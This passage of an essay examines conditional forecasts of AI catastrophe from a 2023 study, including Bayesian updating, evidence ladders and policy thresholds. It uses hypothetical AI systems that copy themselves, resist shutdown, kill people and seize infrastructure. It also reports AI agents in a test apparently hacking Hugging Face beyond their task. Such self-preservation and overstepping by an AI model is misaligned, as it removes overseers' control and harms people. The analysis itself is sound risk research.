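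Two skeptics, Ash and Dean, are the best example of the opposite pattern. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, Ash's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean's would fall from 1% to 0.7%. Since both are skeptics, the difference in outlook between skeptics and concerned people can't explain this. The researcher could ask them separately about growth from AI that people control and growth from AI that is escaping control. If Ash and Dean then agree on each version, they only expected different kinds of growth. If their forecasts still move in opposite directions, they have different theories of what makes AI dangerous. Neither result would be a sign that they ignore evidence, since both have said in advance how the growth would change their forecasts.

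### Innocent explanations for flat forecasts

A flat forecast can be explained in at least five ways that don't imply the view behind it is insulated from evidence, even though flat forecasts are the usual basis for that charge. Each explanation has its own follow-up question.

- **C is irrelevant.** Flint was one of four skeptics who gave the same forecast with and without explosive growth. Flint expected any extinction to come from badly misaligned AI and found it "really tough" to see the link with growth. The researcher can ask what C would have to include for it to matter.
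- **The starting probability is very low.** Someone at 0.1% who gives C a 50% chance can't coherently go above 0.2% if it occurs. The researcher can ask about a less likely and more serious event.
- **The person distrusts the judge.** Eve, a skeptic, thought safety organizations had "powerful incentives" to conclude that AI systems could replicate and avoid shutdown. The researcher can let the person choose the judge, or ask them to suppose that the finding is true.
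- **The person imagines a mild form of C.** Ash could picture AI systems meeting the criteria for that finding "in an underwhelming way". The researcher can ask what the person has in mind, then describe a worse case in detail.
- **C comes too early to bear on 2100.** James, another skeptic, said that his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The researcher can move the deadline for C to 2060, or the deadline for U to 2200.

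Already expecting an event doesn't explain why a forecast would stay the same whether or not it happens. It can explain a small rise when the event happens, but the forecast must then fall by more when it doesn't. Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system would be able to assemble a complicated model car, and stayed at 1.1% either way. If Flint had already counted on this progress in robotics, the forecast should have fallen without it. Flint also said that dangerous AI would need a "major physical penetration in our lives", so robots in general seem to matter to Flint. Building a model car may be too small a step to change the forecast.

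### Doubting the evidence

Forecasters who distrust whoever judges the result can leave their forecasts almost unchanged after a positive report, even if they take the underlying danger seriously. Suppose a skeptic, Laura, puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. She gives a 1% chance that AI systems will be able to replicate and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 1% if she knew that they could. She thinks evaluators would detect the ability 90% of the time if it existed and would wrongly report it 10% of the time if it didn't. After a positive report, she would see only an 8% chance that the ability was real, and her forecast of catastrophe would rise to just 0.17%. If she put the false alarm rate at 30%, her forecast would rise to 0.12%.

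Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself. They test it together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work, and when a prediction fails, they can't tell from logic alone which part to give up. Jon Dorling showed in 1979 that scientists can use Bayes' rule to divide the blame, and that they may reasonably put nearly all of it on an auxiliary assumption. Laura does something similar when she blames the evaluators for a positive report.

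But the same rule limits how long she can keep doing it. If three evaluators whose errors are independent all report the ability, she should be 88% sure that it is real, and her forecast should be about 0.9%. She can stay near 0.1% only if she thinks the evaluators would all be wrong together. Eve's point about incentives is a reason to think they might be. The researcher should then ask for an evaluator without those incentives, or for evidence that doesn't depend on evaluators. If Laura rejects every source anyone can suggest, it is hard to call this ordinary caution.

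A skeptic may well be right that a particular alarming report would probably be false, but they aren't entitled to decide now that every such report will be. Saul Kripke's *dogmatism paradox* seems to justify deciding in advance. If someone knows that a claim is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading, so they seem entitled to ignore such evidence before it arrives. Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can take away the knowledge that justified ignoring it. Conditional forecasts can reveal whether a skeptic has dismissed all alarming reports in advance, but only if the forecasts include evidence that would be very hard to explain away.

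### A ladder of conditions

The researcher can build this into the questionnaire with a series of increasingly severe conditions. Each condition below includes the ones above it, so nobody can answer a severe question by imagining a mild event. The table gives forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 from three invented skeptics, Laura, Martin and Nadia, who all start at 0.1%.

| By 2035 | Laura | Martin | Nadia |
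|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators report that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown in tests | 0.17% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The system does this outside any test, without anyone asking it to | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A year later, governments still can't shut it down | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| It kills a million people to protect itself | 15% | 4% | 0.1% |
| It kills half of humanity and controls most power grids and weapons | 50% | 40% | 0.1% |

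A study that asked only about the first step would find that all three people barely changed their forecasts, because their differences appear at later steps. Laura has doubts about evaluations, but reacts strongly once an AI system escapes. Martin is also open to evidence, but he needs to see many deaths before he changes his mind much. That is a serious problem for a government hoping that early incidents will bring people together.

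Only Nadia's answers support the charge of insulation, and she should have a chance to explain them. Under the 2023 study's definition, a collapse that humanity recovers from isn't an existential catastrophe, and Nadia may think that the surviving half would recover. That is a belief about facts, and the researcher can test it by adding a step, such as one in which the system destroys every large settlement and hunts the survivors. If her forecast stays at 0.1% and she can't say why, the charge is well supported.

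A ladder should also combine different kinds of bad news. Several skeptics in 2023 said their forecasts were low because extinction would require a long chain of events. Suppose someone has five steps in mind, each 25% likely if the earlier ones happen, which makes their forecast about 0.1%. Learning that one step has happened raises it to only 0.4%, which may look like no change, but two steps raise it to 1.6%, three to 6.3% and four to 25%. If someone says their forecast comes from a chain like this, but keeps the same number after being told to assume four of the five steps, the forecast can't really come from that chain.

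The ladder contains only events the researcher thought of, so it should end with the open question "What would take you to 10%?" It helps to add that the answer may be very unlikely, since a person at 0.1% may otherwise think the question is a trick. If a respondent names an event, the researcher can add it to the ladder for everybody. If they say experts they trust would have to be worried, the researcher should ask what might convince those experts.

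Some people may be unable to name any event that would greatly raise their forecast because it starts so low. To go from 0.1% to 10%, a person needs evidence that is about 110 times as likely in worlds that end in catastrophe as in other worlds. Two skeptics finished the 2023 study at one in a million. To reach 10%, they would need evidence that is about 110,000 times as likely, and hardly any single event is that informative. Such a person may weigh each piece of evidence correctly and still be practically impossible to persuade. It then makes more sense to question how they arrived at one in a million than to accuse them of ignoring evidence.

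An open question can also reveal that the starting forecast is wrong. One skeptic, whose forecast was 0.000001%, suggested discussing the chance that events in the next seven years would change it. The skeptic put that chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realized that "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and raised it tenfold. Thinking about how they would respond to future evidence led them to revise the forecast without being shown any evidence about AI.

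### Whether anyone in 2023 was insulated

As a group, the skeptics would change their forecasts in response to evidence. If evaluators found that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown, Gus's forecast would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim's from 0.02% to 5%. The median skeptic's most informative 2030 condition also scored higher, as a percentage of the maximum, than the median concerned participant's. Two skeptics wouldn't react to the replication finding, but it is only the lowest step of the ladder.

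One or two skeptics may have kept their forecasts about the same on nearly every question, which anyone can check in the Forecasting Research Institute's public data. But even someone who did so on every question might have reacted to a worse event, since the most severe AI disaster in the study could be one that caused only economic damage and no deaths.

People concerned about AI risk need the same test in the other direction. They would give forecasts conditional on successive pieces of good news, such as ten years of very capable AI without a serious incident, then a tested theory that explains why the systems are safe. We don't yet know what would lower their forecasts to 1%. In 2023 the concerned group seemed responsive too, since its median forecast would fall to 2% if the alignment problem were solved.

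None of this rules out a difference in worldview. Two people can both respond to evidence and still start from very different assumptions about how fast the world changes, as Pascal and Ash may do. Conditional forecasts about AI can't by themselves show whether such differences extend beyond AI. A researcher would have to ask the same people about other subjects, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Rosenberg and colleagues want to test whether the groups' different levels of trust in theoretical arguments carry over to other debates.

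### Why the forecasts can't show a difference in values

If two people still disagree about the risk after assuming that C has happened, they disagree about what will happen, because P(U|C) is a probability. The difference may come from other facts that the researcher hasn't asked about, or from different background assumptions. It isn't evidence of a difference in values, because people can agree or disagree about P(U|C) whether or not they share the same values.

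Values can still affect the forecasts in at least three ways, most clearly through the definition of catastrophe. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures where AI takes over but people don't immediately die out, although many people would consider some of those futures catastrophes too. The study's definition also excluded a future where all humans choose to become digital beings, which some people would call the end of humanity. Blake, a skeptic, gave a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe but a 1.5% chance of AI causing the death of at least 60% of people within five years. Choosing between these definitions means deciding which losses matter most, and the choice changes Blake's forecast more than sevenfold. Asking about several outcomes at least makes this effect visible.

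The second way is the *standard of proof*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis, because the evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. They need to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call this the problem of *inductive risk*. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it.

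Conditional forecasts follow Jeffrey's advice, which should keep the standard of proof out of them. But that standard can still affect the result when someone has to decide whether C happened. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that value judgments also enter earlier in research, for example when pathologists decide whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumor. An evaluator makes the same kind of judgment when deciding whether an AI system "successfully" avoided shutdown. Evaluators who fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm will say yes sooner, so a forecaster has to guess which error the evaluator will fear more.

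Third, people may adjust their number for caution. Someone who believes the risk is 1% might say 5%, because underestimating it seems worse than overestimating it. Someone else might say 0.1% to avoid sounding alarmist. This does harm when a government uses the forecast. If the government has decided to act on any risk above 3%, the forecast of 5% triggers a policy that the person's real belief of 1% would not, and the person's caution replaces the government's own judgment about how careful to be.

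The skeptics in 2023 seem to have kept their forecasts separate from their views on caution. When asked for the best arguments for concern, they said much more often than the concerned group that very dangerous possibilities call for caution even if they are unlikely. Claire wanted to "prepare/scenario plan for the absolute worst" while giving one of the lowest forecasts in the study. The participant who had been "hedging up" may be an exception. A researcher could measure how much this problem affects forecasts by telling a random half of the participants that a regulator will act on their answers, then comparing their forecasts with those of the other half.

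### Asking for a policy threshold

A more direct way to learn about values is to ask a question that the 2023 study left out: "At what probability of catastrophe would you support this policy?" The policy has to be specific, for example a law requiring a government license to train the largest AI models. Each person then has a forecast and a *threshold*, and supports the policy if the forecast is at or above the threshold. Oscar and Lucy, both invented, illustrate the four possible combinations:

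| | Oscar's forecast and threshold | Lucy's forecast and threshold | Who supports licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast, same threshold | 1%, 0.5% | 1%, 0.5% | Both |
| Same forecast, different thresholds | 1%, 0.5% | 1%, 5% | Oscar |
| Different forecasts, same threshold | 1%, 5% | 25%, 5% | Lucy |
| Different forecasts, different thresholds | 1%, 0.5% | 25%, 5% | Both |

If they have the same forecast and different thresholds, they disagree about licensing without disagreeing about the risk. New evidence could still lead them to agree on licensing, for instance by raising both forecasts above 5%, but there is no difference between their forecasts to explain. If they have different forecasts and the same threshold of 5%, they disagree about licensing because they disagree about the risk, and conditional forecasts can help to explain why. With a shared threshold of 0.5%, they would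 both support licensing despite the 25-fold difference between their forecasts.

When people differ both in how likely they think a catastrophe is and in how much risk they accept, their risk estimates alone don't determine who supports the law. In the table, Oscar and Lucy differ on both but still support it. If Lucy's threshold were 30%, only Oscar would support the law, even though Lucy thinks a catastrophe is 25 times as likely as Oscar does.

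One skeptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, so this person's threshold for action seems to be 1% or less. The median skeptic's forecast for that outcome was 1%, and the median concerned participant's was 32%. If everyone had this skeptic's threshold, the typical members of both groups would support the same policies. Gus also said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But both remarks came from individuals, and neither was about a particular law. Someone might want the government to act at 1% and still want it to do far more at 25%.

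A threshold isn't a pure measure of values either, because it also depends on what a person thinks the policy would achieve. If a policy removes a share r of the risk, its benefit is worth its cost when

P(U) × r × (badness of the catastrophe) ≥ (cost of the policy)

The threshold is therefore the cost divided by the badness of the catastrophe and then by r. Suppose Oscar and Lucy both consider the cost of licensing to be 0.5% as bad as the catastrophe. If Oscar thinks licensing would remove half the risk, his threshold is 1%. If Lucy thinks it would remove only a tenth, hers is 5%. Their values are the same, and their thresholds differ only because they disagree about how well licensing would work. The researcher should therefore also ask for r, and treat only the difference that r doesn't explain as a sign of different values. Even that difference may partly come from different estimates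 of what licensing would cost the economy.

With thresholds, a government could also use the ladder to learn which events would win support for a law, and whether that support would come in time. If Laura and Martin both have a threshold of 1%, Laura would support licensing once an AI system escaped from its tests, while Martin would wait until one had killed a million people.

People may, however, choose a threshold that justifies the position they already hold. Asking half of the participants for their thresholds before their forecasts would show whether the order affects their answers. Some may also refuse to give a single threshold, because they would act on a 1% risk calculated from accident records but not on a 10% risk based on a theoretical argument. The researcher should record that answer as given, because it shows a disagreement about what kind of evidence justifies a law, which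 neither the forecast nor the threshold can capture.

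## Checking whether people update as they said they would

Laura, one of the invented skeptics, said she would raise her forecast from 0.1% to 1.5% if an AI system copied itself and avoided shutdown outside any test. If that happens and she stays at 0.1%, a researcher can show her the earlier answer and ask why. A general statement that she is open to evidence wouldn't allow this check. Most of the conditions in the 2023 study run to 2030, but events have probably met one already and have come close enough to others to start arguments about the wording.

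### The rule and its limits

*Conditionalization* is the rule that connects the earlier forecast with the later one. A person who learns E, and nothing else, should move to the probability they previously gave U on the supposition that E was true:

new P(U) = old P(U|E)

Carlsmith's ticket seller broke this rule by going to 50% after expecting to go to 20%.

E has to include everything the person has learned, which is never only that C occurred. They also learn when it occurred and how serious it was, and they hear other news. Suppose a forecaster says that catastrophe would be 30% likely after a serious AI incident. The incident happens, the major powers agree within a month to inspect each other's AI laboratories, and the forecaster settles on 20%. This differs from the stated 30%, but it follows the rule if the forecaster would have said 20% beforehand for an incident followed by inspections.

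P(U|C) should already allow for whatever C makes more likely, so other news can justify a departure from it only to the extent that the news is surprising. If the forecaster had been sure that an incident would lead to inspections, the 30% already included their effect, and the inspections can't justify a drop to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a concerned participant who reasoned this way in 2023. This person had expected influential people to take AI risk seriously, and went from 25% to 20% because the response had "exceeded my (fairly high) expectations".

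A researcher can calculate how strong the other news would have to be to explain a departure. By Bayes' rule, the odds of U after all the news are the odds of U given C, multiplied by this ratio:

P(other news | C and U) / P(other news | C and not-U)

Kim, a skeptic in the 2023 study, said they would put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% if METR credibly found that AI systems could replicate and avoid shutdown. If METR reported this and Kim then said 3%, the two answers would be consistent only if Kim had also seen other news that was 1.7 times as likely in worlds without a catastrophe as in worlds with one. A strong response from governments could easily be that informative. If Kim said 1%, that other news would have to be 5.2 times as likely, and Kim ought to be able to name it.

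The commitment also applies when an event doesn't happen. Yael gave the METR finding a 31.5% chance by the end of 2030, with a 30.5% chance of catastrophe if it occurred and 19.4% if it didn't. Suppose Yael thought the finding was equally likely in either half of that period. If the first half passes without it, its remaining chance is about 19%, and Yael's forecast of catastrophe should fall from 22.9% to 21.5%. One person's answers are too noisy to reveal a change that small, though a large group's might.

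Averages are generally a better test. A person who trusts their future judgment should expect their later forecast, averaged over everything else that might happen alongside C, to equal P(U|C). Over many people and conditions, the differences between later forecasts and P(U|C) should therefore roughly cancel out. If people typically move half as far as they said they would, they either update too little when the news comes or predicted too large an update beforehand. But participants hear the same news, so 22 people don't provide 22 independent tests. For example, of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts in 2023, three were reacting to the same government and public response.

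### A fair procedure

Most of the work has to happen before C does:

1. Record each person's P(U), P(C) and both conditional forecasts, with a sentence on what they imagine C would look like. Repeat this every year.
2. Agree on a judge, and on a substitute in case the judge is no longer available.
3. Once the judge has ruled, ask for P(U) again within days. Use the original wording and don't show people their earlier answers yet.
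4. Ask for reasons, including any other news that mattered. Then show each person their earlier forecast and let them explain the difference.

The substitute judge is needed because several of the 2023 questions depend on a panel of people who worked for the study's funder that year. People should give their new forecast before seeing their old one because otherwise they may repeat the old number to look consistent.

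News of C will usually reach participants well before any ruling, so a researcher can also ask for P(U) on fixed dates, perhaps every three months. This provides a forecast from shortly before the event, and a change from that forecast is much easier to interpret than a change since 2023.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up when questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters update as they expected. For a condition met in 2026, that would be about four years late. By then it would be nearly impossible to separate the condition's effect on their forecasts from the effect of everything else that had happened.

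### The 2023 conditions in late 2026

The table gives both groups' median forecasts for six conditions, with the concerned group's first. They all come from the ten-minute rounds.

| Condition, by 2030 | P(C) | U if C occurs | U if C does not occur | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% | Probably met |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% | Depends on what counts as code |
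| Developers try to disable or destroy a costly AI system that sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.8% / 0.12% | Depends on whether a pause counts |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% / 3% | 32% / 0.25% | 22% / 0.10% | Depends on what counts as damage |
| Enforced international agreements stop AI research for six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 21.8% / 0.10% | Voluntary pauses by companies don't count |
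| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.20% | 21% / 0.10% | Needs a contest in 2030 |

### A Millennium Prize problem

The first condition was that an AI system be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. An AI system counted as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that someone had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

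On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents a solution by one of its internal systems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and according to the proof, they can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents did the work, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

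Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge also reported that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

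A second claim might meet the condition even if the first one failed. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's. He chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, so a panel would have to decide whether those steps were the "key pieces". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, but the outlet's other article on the claim says that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof.

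OpenAI's work on a third Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics, doesn't meet the condition. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof of the first part on November 10, but that the second part, the "mass gap", remains unsolved.

A panel would probably rule that AI has met the mathematics condition, since the wording doesn't require the Clay Institute to award a prize. If so, the skeptics forecast it better. Their median of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, and the concerned group's 10% gets 0.81, though one question is weak evidence of anyone's general accuracy.

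By their own forecasts, neither group should now change its estimate of the risk much. The median skeptic's forecast would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower with the solution than without it. A skeptic who has since moved to 1% and cites these proofs has updated much more than that forecast implied, but the ten-minute forecast may have been careless.

The form and timing of the event could also justify a bigger update. Forecasters may have taken "prompts to an AI system" to mean a mathematician consulting a chatbot, rather than 10,000 agents. The solution came more than three years before the deadline. P(U|C) is an average over all the ways and times that C could happen, so an early and dramatic version can reasonably have a larger effect than the average one. A researcher could allow for timing by asking for a separate conditional forecast for each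 year in which C might first occur.

The mathematical results also bear on the coding condition, which neither group thought unlikely. The Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof runs to about a million lines of code, a hundred times as many as the condition requires. Software has checked its logic, so in one sense it is free of bugs. But it is a proof, and the people who wrote the question may have had in mind a program that does something for its users. One success also wouldn't show that AI can do this "reliably". Whether the condition is judged to be met would matter to the concerned group, whose median forecast of catastrophe is 25% if AI meets it and 16% if it doesn't.

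### Power-seeking and shutdown

The shutdown condition lists seven kinds of power-seeking behavior, and a single instance of any of them is enough. They include taking control of a bank account, manipulating people, acquiring a large amount of computing power, and hacking, all without human direction. The developers must then try to disable or destroy the system, by choice or because a regulator orders it, and the system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. (A similar question by McCaslin and colleagues, with a deadline of 2050, sets the cost at $5 million.)

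The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the obvious candidate for this check. OpenAI concluded that AI agents it was testing had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it later paused part of its training.

Hacking is on the list, but a judge would have to decide whether the agents acted autonomously. They were taking part in a test of hacking ability, so someone had asked them to hack something, though not Hugging Face. The response also may or may not have been strong enough to meet the condition. Stopping the running agents disables those copies but leaves the underlying model intact. Pausing training also leaves it intact, and the company can resume whenever it likes. Some readers might call this disabling the system, while others might say the condition requires the developer to give the system up.

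A forecaster doesn't have to wait for the judge. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who wanted scientists to report probabilities, also gave a rule for uncertain evidence. If q is the person's new probability that C will resolve "yes", then:

new P(U) = q × P(U|C) + (1 − q) × P(U|not-C)

In 2023, a forecaster with the concerned group's median answers to this question would have given C a 30% chance, which implied a 21.4% chance of catastrophe. If the incident raises their probability of an eventual "yes" to 70%, then by Jeffrey's rule their probability of catastrophe should rise to 26.3%. It should reach 30% only if they become certain of a "yes". The rule assumes that the incident has changed only the probability of C. If the forecaster also learned from it how well developers respond to trouble, the two conditional forecasts are out of date.

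A real incident can also meet several conditions at once. Another 2023 question asked whether a leading model would give a significant example of power-seeking by deceiving human experts over a sustained period. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 18% if this happened and 21.3% if it didn't, which suggests that it would mildly reassure them. If a model deceived experts in this way and its developers then destroyed it, the answer about deception would imply a lower forecast and the answer about destruction a much higher one. Nobody asked participants about both conditions together, so their 2023 answers don't commit them to any particular reaction.

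### Conditions that remain open

The pauses after the Hugging Face incident can't meet the six-month halt condition, which requires enforced international agreements. A concerned participant who is reassured by a voluntary pause isn't contradicting any forecast they gave in 2023, because none of the study's questions covered voluntary pauses.

For the warning shot, the ten-minute question sets a threshold of $10 billion in damage but doesn't define damage. The longer question, about escalating disasters, excludes falls in a company's market value. If a cyberattack by AI agents caused $1 billion of repairs and lost work and cut share values by $20 billion, it would meet the first half of the longer question. Under the ten-minute question, people could argue indefinitely about whether the fall in share values counts as damage. Anyone judging either question would need an estimate of the economic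 losses, which may take months to produce.

Some conditions can't resolve early. The forecasting condition describes a contest in 2030 on 100 standardized questions, half with long data records (such as the price of oil) and half without. An AI system that outperformed superforecasters in 2026 would make a "yes" more likely but wouldn't settle the condition. The conditions about public concern and superforecasters changing their minds depend on surveys in 2030. Forecasters can still apply Jeffrey's rule to these conditions by partly updating their risk forecasts as their probability for C changes.

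### How people have updated in practice

The 2023 study contains some evidence that people don't update as they expect to. Concerned participants often expected policy conditions to change their forecasts only slightly, yet a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially during the project because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues say this seems inconsistent.

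This may be less inconsistent than it looks, because the policy conditions were about laws and regulations that governments had adopted, while the participants were reacting to public statements and a change of mood. An unexpected change of mood can be important news even if no law follows. And after an hour's thought, the concerned group did expect policy to matter. A proper check would look up what each person who changed their mind had said about policy, and the study's public data should make that possible.

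Psychologists have tested the general question in much simpler settings. In three experiments, Jiaying Zhao and colleagues found that supposing something was true changed people's probabilities less than learning it did (*Updating: Learning versus Supposing*, 2012). If this also holds for AI risk, people will tend to update more than their conditional forecasts suggest, and events could narrow the disagreement more than flat forecasts imply. But the result may not generalize from short experiments to forecasts about 2100, where people also have a public position to defend.

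The 2022 tournament shows how wrong people can be about C itself. Superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so the superforecasters had underestimated the pace of progress by about ten years and the experts by about five. But the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so neither has a strong reason to adopt the other's estimate of the risk.

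### Earlier dates and higher risk

After a surprise like this, people may expect powerful AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. Surveys need to measure these two changes separately, because the effect of an earlier date on forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 varies widely from person to person.

Two invented forecasters, Sofia and Tomas, both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and expect it around 2060 if it does. Sofia thinks it would then carry a 0.005% risk of catastrophe each year. Over the 40 years from 2060, that makes her forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 0.18%. Tomas thinks it would carry a 25% risk in the first ten years after its arrival and almost none afterwards, so his forecast is 22.5%.

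Now both decide that the likely date is 2030. Sofia has 70 years of exposure to count instead of 40, so her forecast rises to about 0.32%. Tomas stays at 22.5%, because the dangerous decade falls before 2100 either way. They have made the same change to their timelines, but only Sofia appears to have become more worried. Neither has changed their mind about how dangerous the technology is. (Tomas might reasonably do so if he thinks that an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.)

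Earlier dates would also matter a lot for the real skeptics of 2023, whose median forecasts for a broad set of bad outcomes were 7.6% before 2100 and 12% for the following century. If everything they expected came a century sooner, the total for this century would be close to 20%. A skeptic who moves their dates that much earlier but keeps the same forecast for 2100 must also have come to think that AI is safer or that society will handle it better, and the researcher should ask which.

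A survey can separate the two changes by asking when powerful AI will arrive and, separately, how likely a catastrophe would be if it arrived in a particular year. The LEAP experts' 2026 answers for 2100 come close to answering the second question: 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. In 2030 the institute can ask the same people again. If progress has been rapid and they say 4% instead of 10%, they should explain the difference, and they may have a good reason for it.
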